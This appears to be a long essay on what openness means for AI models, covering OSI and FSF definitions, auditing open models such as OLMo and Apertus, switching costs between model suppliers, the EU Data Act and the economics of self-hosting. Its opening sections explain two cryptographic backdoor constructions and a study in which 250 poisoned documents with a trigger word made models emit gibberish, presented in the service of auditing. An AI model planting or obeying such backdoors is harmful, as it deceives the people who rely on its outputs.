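Better tools might still miss something that a model's maker planted on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) studies this problem through a hypothetical bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor wants to sell applicants a secret adjustment, such as tiny changes to the figures on the form, that turns a refusal into an approval.

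Their most general construction works for any such model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The contractor adds a step that reverses the model's answer if one part of the application contains a valid signature of the rest. If secure digital signatures exist, nobody who can only send the model questions can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without this step. Someone who could read the model would see the extra step, so this result mostly concerns hosted models.

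The other construction hides the backdoor even from a person who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only a narrow type of model. The model computes a set of features from its input x:

φ(i) = cos(2π(g(i)·x + b(i)))

Each g(i) is a list of random numbers and each b(i) is a random shift. Training never changes them and only sets a weight w(i) for each feature. The model approves if the sum of w(i)φ(i) is positive and refuses if it is negative.

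A dishonest contractor picks a secret adjustment s and draws each g(i) so that g(i)·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any input then moves every cosine by half a turn, which changes the sign of every feature and of the sum, so the answer flips. Telling these lists from honestly random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve, though nobody has proved it.

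The theorem means that nobody can promise, for models in general, that publishing weights and data will expose a backdoor. It does not show that any language model contains a backdoor of this kind, since training a language model changes all of its layers. In this construction the contractor tampered only with the random numbers, so a more useful safeguard would be to require that those numbers come from a public source nobody controls.

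An outsider can also plant a backdoor by putting documents where a developer will collect them for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the attacker needs a roughly constant number of documents, not a fixed percentage of the training text as researchers had generally assumed. Supplying a fixed percentage would be hopeless for a model trained on much of the web.

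Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

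The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and fairly harmless. Their experiment leaves open whether so few documents could teach a model something more dangerous, such as inserting flaws into code, or could affect models many times larger. The result is still relevant to auditing, because outsiders who suspect a particular trigger can search the training text for it only if the developer publishes all of that text, not just the weights.

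### Why nobody can rebuild a large model exactly

The closest equivalent to a reproducible build would be to train the model again from its published data and code, then compare the weights. This would cost millions of dollars for a large model, and the new weights would probably still differ.

Some of the causes are easy to deal with. The starting weights and the order of the documents are random, but a developer can record both. In 2023, the non-profit group EleutherAI did something close to this with its Pythia models, publishing the exact order of the training data and 154 snapshots of each model from different stages of training.

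Rounding is a harder problem for anyone trying to repeat a training run exactly. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but thousands of them work on one model and may combine their results in a different order each time. Each step of training builds on the last, so tiny differences grow until the weights differ throughout. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that a trainer can record its rounding decisions so that someone with a different type of chip can repeat the training exactly, but they did this for small models.

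A second training run can still produce a model that behaves much like the original. Such a match is good evidence that the developer described the training recipe honestly, but it does little to rule out a backdoor in the original, because a backdoor affects only inputs that the person comparing the models would not know to try.

### What counts as open-source AI

Because of these difficulties, people who agree about free software disagree about what a free model would be. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. It requires a developer to release the weights and the code for training and running the model under open terms. For the training data, it requires only a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, along with a list of the public data and where to get it. The organisation reasoned that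 some useful data, such as medical records, can never be public.

In the Open Source Initiative forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, one contributor objected that collecting and curating data is most of the work on many models, so outsiders without the data can't properly collaborate. The contributor found this ironic because open source advocates had long recommended their approach as good for collaboration.

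The Free Software Foundation would require the training data itself. In an FSF talk in February 2025, Kooyman and Siewicz argued that further training is not enough because it can't remove a bias a model has already learned, though they also listed this among the questions they had not settled. They would call every system either free or nonfree, and did not want to lower the standard just because it is hard for large language models to meet.

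The two organisations are somewhat closer than this suggests. In the forum discussion, a contributor who spoke for the Open Source Initiative noted that neither organisation treats training data as source code in the usual sense. The contributor also quoted the foundation's concession that using a nonfree model trained on private medical data "could be ethically excusable".

Others give the weights more importance. On the Emacs mailing list in 2023, Stallman wrote that it was not crucial whether weights are "just data" or something closer to a program. He was certain that they are part of the control over the system's behaviour, and that developers therefore ought to release them under a free licence. In a reader comment on LWN, SLi (2023, in *DeVault*) went further and argued that weights are often the more practical source for people who want to adapt a model, since even someone with the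 data and code might not be able to reproduce it. SLi thought publishing the data and code without the weights would not be open enough.

Debian has rules about what its main collection may include, and in 2025 a developer proposed that it reject models whose makers withhold the training data, even if the weights have a free licence. An appendix to the proposal acknowledges that such a model may satisfy the Open Source Initiative's definition. The developer withdrew the proposal before a vote.

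Much of this disagreement arises because the parties are asking what a model is with different uses in mind. Someone who wants to keep a model running or adapt its style mainly needs the weights, as SLi argued. An auditor also needs the data, and a description of it would often be inadequate. For example, a summary of the websites a developer used would not help anyone find 250 planted documents.

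### What OLMo and Apertus let people verify

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the weights, training text, code and many training snapshots for its OLMo language models. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that finds, within seconds, passages in the training text that match parts of a model's answer word for word. If the model makes an odd claim, a user can see whether the same words appear in its training text. A match does not prove that the passage caused the answer, but it gives the user a starting point for investigating the claim.

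Published training data also lets outsiders check a developer's test scores. Developers advertise their models' scores on standard sets of questions, and a model that has seen the questions in training will look better than it is. Anyone can search OLMo's training text for the questions. With most open-weight models, outsiders can only look for indirect signs, such as the model's ability to complete a test question from its first few words.

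Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025. They say they left out from its training data any web pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, including copies from earlier years. They published the programs that prepared the data, so a website owner with some technical skill can check how they did this. They also used a training method meant to stop the model from memorising text. Outsiders can test this by giving the model the start of a document from its training data and seeing whether it recites the rest.

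Neither model is as capable as the best closed ones, so users who want this openness get weaker performance. Publishing the data also doesn't make the model itself easier to interpret. A person who wants to know why OLMo gave a particular answer still has to make sense of its neurons, as with any other model.

### Siegel's essay and the opaque blobs

David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, argued for this fuller kind of openness in his July 2026 essay. In the 1980s he had the office next to Stallman's at MIT. He used to insist that software would advance only if companies kept control of their code, but Stallman persuaded him otherwise over about two years.

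Siegel fears that if most science comes to depend on AI, a few companies that keep AI closed will also close off much of science. He compares them to companies that buy every library, decide which books people may read and quietly rewrite some of them. A doctor or judge who relies on such a model can't fully understand its results. Siegel argues that asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because it makes up its stated reasons afterwards and "an explanation is not an audit". His argument is a little too strong, since developers do catch some bad behaviour by reading models' written reasoning. But Lindsey's worry that this method will become less reliable supports him.

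Siegel then distinguishes the code that runs a model from the code that built it. He thinks the code that built it and the training data matter more for nearly everything he cares about, but most companies that release weights withhold both. Their users get "magic numbers" that they can run but not explain. He adds that these companies have not promised to release their next models. He argues against the objection that open models are too dangerous, saying that society does not keep physics secret just because someone might misuse it, and that the proper test is whether open models add meaningful risk beyond what is already available. He wants governments, companies and charities to fund open models, and AI built with public money to be open by default.

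Heartbleed and xz support the claim that public code lets outsiders find problems when somebody has the time and the means to look. That is more modest than Siegel's claim that openness decisively won the old argument about security. He also expects too much from seeing how a model was built. Outsiders can use the training data and code to find poisoned documents, inflated test scores and false claims about data, but not to explain to a doctor why the model suggested a particular diagnosis.

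In a thread about TheAhmadOsman's campaign statement on the programming forum Lobsters, one reader wrote that open source AI doesn't exist. The reader described downloadable models as "opaque blobs" from giant companies that spend millions of dollars on each version and decide everything that goes into it. Because an ordinary person can't inspect how such a model was made or rebuild it, the reader called running one at home an act of "cultivated dependence".

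Others replied that some publicly funded models come with their data and methods, and one asked whether using the Linux kernel would also count as cultivated dependence. The kernel comparison is only partly fair, because volunteers can maintain their own version of the kernel but could not afford to retrain a large model. The critic is therefore right about most downloadable models, and Siegel's complaint about magic numbers is nearly the same. The Lobsters reader thought the campaigners might as well write a manifesto for cold fusion, whereas Siegel concludes that the public should pay for models that people can examine and rebuild.

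## What it costs to change models

People who can't inspect a model or stop its maker from changing it still have some protection if they can easily leave, because a company that expects to lose dissatisfied customers has a reason to treat them well. Critics of hosted models argue that leaving is too hard for this threat to work. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports them, since customers changed models constantly but changed companies much less often.

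### How free software makes suppliers replaceable

A firm that kept ten years of documents in one company's secret file format had to keep buying that company's word processor to read them. Anyone can read an open-source program's code to see how it stores its files, so users can move their work to another program.

Free software also lets several suppliers sell the same product. A business that keeps its records in PostgreSQL, a free database, can choose among many companies that host and repair it. If its supplier raises prices, the business can move to another and keep the same software.

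If users object to what a project's developer does, they can start a fork, which continues the project independently from a copy of its code. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, replaced its free licence with terms that restricted cloud companies from selling the program as a service. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last free version, with support from Amazon and Google. Most users could switch with few changes because Valkey was nearly the same program. In May 2025 Redis began offering a free licence again, which also helped users who had stayed.

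Users of a hosted open-weight model keep some of these advantages, since several companies can run the same weights. Users of a closed model can't fork it, so they have to move to a different model, which may answer the same questions differently.

### The price of staying

Suppose your supplier charges m dollars more per million tokens than a rival whose model is equally good. You use q million tokens a month and are planning T months ahead, so staying will cost you an extra mqT. Leaving costs S once, for all the work of moving. You gain by leaving only if mqT is greater than S, so the most your supplier can overcharge you before you gain by leaving is:

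m = S / (qT)

For example, a business that uses 10 billion tokens a month will use 120 billion over a 12-month horizon. If moving costs $30,000, the supplier can charge up to $0.25 more per million tokens. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese report on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, gives average prices per million tokens of about $0.70 for closed models and $0.13 for open ones, so an extra $0.25 would be a large overcharge. The supplier could also exploit its advantage in other ways, such as slower service or stricter terms.

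The result depends heavily on T. A customer who expects to change models again in three months has to recover the $30,000 by then, so the limit rises to $1.00 per million. Rapid progress can therefore make a customer less willing to move to a rival, because a better model may come out before the savings cover the cost of moving.

In the formula, S should include only the extra cost of leaving. Suppliers retire their models, so a customer who stays will also have to test a new one eventually. If adapting to the supplier's next model would cost $20,000 and adapting to a rival's would cost $30,000, S is only the $10,000 difference, and the limit falls to about 8 cents. Forced retirements annoy customers, but they are also a good time to change suppliers.

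### What a customer has to rebuild

S depends partly on what the customer uses the model for. In *The agency stack*, Isene describes replacing most of the programs on his desktop with ones he built in five weeks using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A critic asked how free software could be liberating if he had locked himself into an expensive closed product. Isene, who has advocated free software since 1999, conceded that he had a new dependency but argued that he was risking "velocity, not possession". If Anthropic vanished, he would write new code more slowly, but he would still have the programs and could change them.

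That is a good answer for someone who uses a model to make things, but not for a business whose product sends every customer's question to a model. That product stops working when the model does, and the business then has to rebuild whatever it fitted to the old model.

The programming interface is usually the easiest part to change. Many companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a developer may only need to change a web address, an access key and the model's name. Gateway services such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway make this easier still by taking requests in one format and passing them to whichever company's model the customer selects.

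Prompts and tests take more work. Suppose a firm has a model read invoices and return the amount due as a plain number. A new model might add a currency sign, which could break the accounting program that reads the answer. Someone has to run a batch of old invoices through the new model, find the errors, rewrite the instructions and try again. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on usage records from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, warns that the same prompts and tools can produce different results across models. Datadog also estimates that system prompts made up 69% of the text those customers sent to models. That figure shows how much of a typical request a customer might have to retune. It doesn't measure the effort of writing the prompts, since a prompt written once counts again every time the program sends it.

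Customers often put off this work. In March 2026, 22% of the organisations in Datadog's data still used GPT-4o, nearly two years after its release. Price probably also discouraged customers from moving to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google launched in May at a higher price than Gemini 3.0 Flash. At the end of that month, the old model still had 90% of the family's tokens and the new one 7%, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026* (2026). Customers can stay on an older model only until its maker retires it.

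Agent software can be a stronger tie. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor. A program called a harness decides what the agent may do and what happens when a step fails. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on 169 organisations that answered a VentureBeat survey in August. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's agent tools, 52 built mainly on them, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Asked about letting a model maker control this software, 28% of all respondents worried about inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% about lock-in, which is a similar concern. The respondents chose to take part, and the leading platform changed almost every month as the sample changed, so the survey is a poor guide to which company is ahead.

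Some harnesses work with any model. In *Claude Code used to be the obvious choice*, Belshaw describes moving most of his work from Claude Code to OpenCode, an open-source harness. He disliked a new Claude model and was uneasy about depending on one American company. He recreated two Claude commands he relied on, and one of his favourite plugins worked without changes. He kept a cheaper Claude subscription for planning documents, which he thought still needed a frontier model.

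Stored memory makes switching harder for individuals than for businesses. A chat service that has stored your job, your family's names and how you like your answers is more convenient than one without that information. You can usually download your old conversations, and Anthropic gives new users a prompt to paste into their previous chatbot that asks for a list of what it has stored about them. But the list only carries over facts. People who were attached to GPT-4o wanted the model itself, which their old conversations could not replace.

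Customers who fine-tune a closed model can't take the resulting weights to another provider, so fine-tuning could tie them to their provider more than anything else does. But large companies seem to be fine-tuning less. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of executives at 100 of them, found a move away from fine-tuning and towards better prompts and sending different tasks to different models. Startups still often fine-tune, but they use open models, whose weights they can keep.

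Staff get used to a tool, and lawyers and security teams take time to approve a new supplier. A hospital, for example, has to agree with a supplier on how long the supplier will keep patients' records and who may read them. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of the companies they studied preferred to buy from existing suppliers when they could, partly because it simplified purchasing. Many large firms buy access to models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and one agreement with a cloud company can cover models from several makers. This makes it easier to change models but gives the firm another reason to stay with its cloud company.

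### How often customers move

Estimates of how often companies switch depend on whether they count changes of model or changes of supplier. In the summer of 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) asked 150 technical leaders about the past year. Only 11% had changed suppliers, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had not switched at all. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, reports that 55% of chief information officers have switched models at least once, mainly to cut costs. The 11% and 55% figures could both be right, because Dataiku's covers any past switch and may include upgrades.

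Individual models lose users quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's finding that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates that from under 10% to about 40% of customers still use a model five months after starting, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary business software. But these figures count someone who moves from one Claude model to the next as a lost customer, even though that person is still Anthropic's customer.

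Customers may stay with one supplier because they are stuck or because they are satisfied. Menlo Ventures thought that switching was fairly easy but increasingly rare, which suggests satisfaction. However, the firm has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that view.

Large shifts in market share suggest that not every customer is locked in, but they are weaker evidence that existing customers can leave cheaply than they appear. A company can lose share in a growing market without losing customers. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in Menlo's end-of-year report that OpenAI's share of American businesses' spending on model APIs had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Datadog found that OpenAI's share among Datadog's customers fell from 75% to 63% in a year, even as the number using OpenAI more than doubled. Much of the change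 may therefore come from new customers, who have nothing to rebuild.

### Using several models at once

Many customers keep more than one supplier. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the companies they studied used at least three model families in testing or production. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. Over 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data used three or more models, though these could all come from one company. Okta, which manages sign-ons for businesses, found in June 2026 that most of its customers used more than one AI platform. It counts Microsoft 365 as an AI platform, so an office that used Word and ChatGPT would count as using two.

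On Vercel's gateway, most applications with over a million requests used at least 11 models, while the smallest mostly used one. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, customers who use open models show no loyalty to particular makers. Vercel's customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so they probably switch more than most.

A firm that uses several models does not necessarily have a backup for each. It may send difficult programming to Claude and simple summaries to DeepSeek, a much cheaper Chinese model. If it lost Claude, it would be better prepared than a firm with one supplier, since it would already have accounts with other suppliers and some experience of their models, but it would still have to test a replacement for the programming work.

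### What customers did after the June shutdown

The government order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 gave customers a reason to switch. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) has the best data on what they did. In its first four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, and it was then unavailable for the rest of the month. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, and OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%.

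That isn't clear evidence that customers left, because Anthropic's share in April had also been 61%, and monthly figures don't separate the days before the order from the days after it. The newspaper article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the order slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, and that growth later recovered.

Rivals tried to take advantage of the shutdown. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai made its open-weight model GLM 5.2 available through the API, at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. The model's daily use on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the company's pitch that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". The shutdown may have contributed to the growth, but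 customers were already moving towards cheap models. DeepSeek's share of tokens on the gateway had jumped from under 1% to 17% in May, before the order.

Fast substitution is evidence against the worst fears about lock-in. Applications kept running, and developers could try a rival's model within hours. But after only three days, hardly anyone had tuned prompts or trained staff for Fable 5, so S in the formula was close to zero.

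It also happened when good alternatives existed. Gordon reports that DeepSeek's V4 performed at about the level of the best American models from February and March, and DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the frontier. A customer who needed something only Fable 5 could do would have had no substitute at any price, and low switching costs don't solve that kind of scarcity. The formula assumes an equal rival, so it leaves out whatever a supplier can charge for a better model. This is probably the larger amount at present, since customers had rushed to use Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens of output even though DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48.

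Rivals would also need enough computers to serve the customers who switched. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, customers responsible for about 61% of the gateway's spending would have needed a new supplier that evening. Datadog counted nearly 8.4 million requests that failed in March 2026 because customers had exceeded their rate limits, the caps companies set on each customer's use. A company that already has to ration its service couldn't take in most of a competitor's customers overnight.

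When Fable 5 returned in July, Zheng (2026) advised Vercel's customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* to set up automatic fallbacks to other models, because Fable 5's new safety filters might block routine coding requests. A tested fallback from a different company protects just as well against a government order.

### Three companies and 88% of the spending

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) argues that three companies account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of model APIs, which gives them great power over prices and terms. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit if readers agreed.

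Tully and colleagues got the 88% figure in their 2025 report by adding the shares for Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%). They had asked 495 American decision-makers what share of their AI work went to each model, weighted the answers by business size, and compared the results with published financial figures. They sometimes call the result a share of usage, but they explain in their notes that it approximates spending.

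The figure was out of date within two months of Kostanyan's article. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put Anthropic's share of spending at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, a total of 95%, so spending is even more concentrated than Kostanyan wrote. Usage is less concentrated than spending because open models are cheap. Their share of businesses' tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%.

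These surveys are better evidence that a few companies dominate than of which one leads. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found Anthropic ahead. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found in January 2026 that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending. Both firms disclose their investments. Part of the difference may come from whom they asked, since Wang and colleagues left out coding startups, which tend to favour Claude.

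Market concentration and lock-in are different problems, though each makes the other worse. If three companies held 95% of a market but customers could switch in an afternoon, the companies would still have to compete for them. But customers with only two or three companies to choose from have less protection if those companies raise their prices or adopt similar terms.

### Terms against building a rival

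The contracts for the leading closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid customers to use the services to develop competing models, which restricts one way of leaving. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the answers they receive but forbid using them for that purpose.

Suppose an insurance company has paid to have a hosted model summarise a million claims. The stored summaries would be excellent material for training a small model of its own to do the same job without the supplier, a process called distillation. If the supplier's terms forbid using outputs to train models that "compete" with it, it is debatable whether they cover a small model for internal use, and a cautious company would ask a lawyer first. OpenAI began offering its own distillation service in October 2024, but the service trains another OpenAI model, which stays on OpenAI's servers.

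BitKeeper's licence barred people from using the program at all if they or their employers worked on a competing one, whereas AI companies generally let customers build a rival model as long as they don't use the hosted model to do it.

The licence for a model with downloadable weights can also restrict how people use the model's output. Until July 2024, Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models forbade using their output to improve other companies' language models. Free software licences can't forbid people from using a program's output to compete with it.

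Model makers mostly worry about distillation by other developers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Gordon notes that OpenAI has made similar accusations against Chinese developers. If Anthropic is right, these companies were not ordinary customers trying to switch to another model.

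In *Gaslighting Openness*, Ronacher (2026), a longtime open source programmer, objects that Anthropic trained its models on public works but blocks open source developers from learning from those models. Ronacher accepts that some of Anthropic's restrictions may be defensible but thinks the company presents commercial interests as safety. The complaint about unequal treatment is strong, because an AI company that learns from millions of authors without asking each of them is in a weak position to call learning from its own answers theft. Its better argument is that a rival that can cheaply copy an expensive model's abilities reduces the reward for making one. Neither argument justifies using fake accounts or stopping an insurer from training a small model on summaries it has paid for.

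### Anthropic's block on outside coding tools

Anthropic also used its control of accounts to tie its cheapest prices to its own software. A Claude subscription has a flat fee, and heavy users get much more work out of it than they would by spending the same money on the API, which charges by the token. By late 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, a newsletter article about OpenCode, several outside coding tools let people log in with their Claude subscriptions by sending Anthropic's servers the signals that normally identified Claude Code.

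On 9 January 2026 Anthropic began rejecting those logins, and on 19 February it added a ban to its terms. Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenCode by paying API prices. Anthropic's complaint was reasonable, because the tools were posing as its own program to get that program's price. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web programming framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "terrible policy for a company built on training models on our code".

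A developer who works in OpenCode can replace Claude with a rival's model and keep the same commands and habits, but one who works in Claude Code also has to learn a new tool. By making Claude cheaper in Claude Code, Anthropic encouraged developers to form habits that would later make leaving harder.

The block also sent people to OpenCode, whose GitHub page gained 18,000 stars (bookmarks that show interest) in two weeks. Stars don't measure how many of these people stopped paying Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, let subscribers use their ChatGPT accounts in OpenCode and several similar tools. *Escape Velocity* observes that OpenCode has become a dependency itself, since other products now run on it. But its licence lets anyone copy it and keep developing it, so its users could respond to an unwelcome change as Redis's users did.

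### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act gives customers some rights to switch providers. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover companies anywhere that provide "data processing services" to customers in the EU. Lawmakers wrote them mainly with cloud computing in mind.

Under the EU Data Act, a provider must let a customer start switching with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must hand over the customer's data in a commonly used, machine-readable format and keep the data available for at least 30 days after the move period ends. Until January 2027 it may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and after that it may charge nothing. The Act still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

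The definition of a data processing service doesn't mention AI models. It covers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink as needed, and the Act's introductory text makes clear that these can include software as well as rented machines. A model API fits this description fairly well, because customers send work to a shared pool of computers and use as much as they need. A provider could argue that it sells answers and that its customers never control any computing resources. Including model APIs seems the better reading, but it depends on interpreting general wording.

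Even on that reading, the Act would remove only the smaller part of the cost of switching. Customers could demand their stored prompts, conversations and records, which would help most where a provider keeps an agent's memory on its own servers. But text files are cheap to transfer, so the ban on switching charges would save customers little, and they would still have to rewrite and test their prompts for the new model. A customer who had fine-tuned a closed model could probably recover the training examples but not the resulting weights, because the Act excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets.

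## What it takes to run one's own copy

The free software movement's remedy for dependence was a copy of the program on the user's own computer, and it never put much faith in contracts or switching rights. For most programs, a copy needs only some disk space. A copy of an AI model also needs a machine that can run it, which may be a gaming PC or a cluster of chips that rents for $47,000 a month. The copy also becomes outdated, and few people can train a replacement.

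### How much memory a model needs

A computer uses a model's weights again for every token it writes. It therefore keeps them in the fast memory attached to its graphics chips, because reading them from a disk each time would be hopelessly slow. The memory needed is roughly:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often publish weights at two bytes each. Quantising them to 4 bits, or half a byte, shrinks the file to a quarter of the size and usually reduces accuracy a little.

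Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has about 30 billion weights, so at 4 bits each they should take up 15 GB. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* lists the quantised version at 16.8 GB, which is larger because the format keeps some weights at higher precision. Conversations and images also take up memory, and Meta puts the total at 17 to 20 GB, which fits on a gaming card with 24 GB. Across 15 benchmarks, the quantised version was on average 1% less accurate than the full-precision model.

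Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight it should need 1,400 GB, but a server with eight 141 GB chips holds only 1,128 GB. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded the actual files and measured 1,561 GB. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, K3 barely fits on one of Nvidia's newer eight-chip B300 servers and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 chips.

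K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of separate groups of weights called experts. It has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that 104 billion weights are active at a time, under 4% of the total. Activating so few weights at a time saves much calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts. Quantising K3 further does not help much either, according to Yotta Labs (2026), because Moonshot had already trained it to work at about 4 bits.

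### When a copy saves money

Suppose a hosted service charges p dollars per million tokens. Your own machine costs F dollars a month however little you use it, plus c dollars per million tokens for running costs such as electricity. The two options cost the same when you use V million tokens a month:

V = F / (p − c)

The hosting company Featherless charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for Muse Glimmer. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price p is $0.50 per million. An RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, rented for $0.37 an hour in May 2026, according to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), which comes to $270 for a month of 730 hours. The rent includes electricity, so c is zero, and renting the card costs the same as using Featherless when V is 540 million tokens a month.

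Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or $46,720 a month. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists a hosted price of $1.54 per million tokens for K3.1 Pro, a successor of the same size released in November. If K3.1 Pro runs on the same chips, V, the volume at which running one's own copy costs the same as using the hosted model, is about 30 billion tokens a month.

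| | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 30 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Memory at exactly 4 bits | 15 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Size of the published files | 16.8 GB | 1,561 GB |
| Rented hardware | One 32 GB card | 32 chips with 80 GB each |
| Rent per month | $270 | $46,720 |
| Hosted price per million tokens | $0.50 | $1.54 (K3.1 Pro) |
| Break-even volume per month | 540 million tokens | 30 billion tokens |

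Few people use close to 540 million tokens a month, the length of about 4,000 novels. Someone who exchanges 50,000 tokens a day with Muse Glimmer would pay Featherless about 75 cents a month.

Coding agents use far more tokens, but many of these are cheap. An agent sends the same files again at every step, and Featherless charges only $0.04 per million tokens for input it has recently processed. If 90% of an agent's tokens are repeated input, 8% are new input and 2% are output, p falls to about 8 cents and V rises to 3.3 billion.

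The answer is different for someone who already owns a suitable card, such as a gamer, because F is then close to zero. Meta measured Muse Glimmer at 233 tokens a second on an RTX 5090. At that speed, a million tokens takes about 70 minutes and, at the card's full 575 watts, costs around 10 cents in electricity. Featherless charges $1.10 for the same number of tokens.

For a business, staff time may matter more than hardware. If an engineer spends $5,000 worth of time a month looking after Muse Glimmer, F and V both rise almost twentyfold. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, the most commonly cited obstacles to using open models were infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

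### Why hosts can charge so little

The formula can give a break-even volume higher than the machine can serve. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of one A100, an older Nvidia chip, rented from Microsoft for $2,241 a month. Against a hosted price of $0.60 per million tokens, the chip would break even at 3.7 billion tokens a month, but in tests it could serve only about 288 million.

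According to the paper, saving money would take more than one chip. But adding chips that work at the same rate would not help, because each would cost another $2,241 and the tokens would still cost about $7.80 per million. To compete with a hosted price of $0.60, the customer has to get many more tokens out of each chip.

Hosts do this by answering many requests at once. To write one token for one person, a chip has to read through the weights in its memory. An RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 GB a second, so it can get through Muse Glimmer's 16.8 GB file at most 107 times a second. Meta measured 75 tokens a second for a single user, which is reasonably close. (The 233 tokens a second came from adding a small second model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that Muse Glimmer can check them all in one pass.)

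The chip spends most of that time waiting for data from its memory. If fifty people are using the model at once, the chip can use one pass through the weights to write a token for each of them in little extra time. An A100 running a model with 8 billion weights can process 4,000 to 5,000 tokens a second when it handles 64 requests together, according to benchmarks cited in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026). The A100 that cost $7.80 per million tokens ran at about 160 a second, though the model's size also affects the speed.

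Batching has limits, because every conversation takes up memory and a chip with more users answers each of them more slowly. For K3, vLLM's developers say the arrangement that gives one user the fastest answers leaves less room for other conversations.

Hosts also keep their chips busy at night. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for Kimi K2, K3's smaller predecessor, at $240,000 and its capacity at 507 million tokens a month, equivalent to 800 tokens a second for eight hours a day, 22 days a month. Spread over three years, the hardware alone would cost about $13 per million tokens, or about $3 if it ran around the clock. Running around the clock is easier for a host with customers on several continents than for one office.

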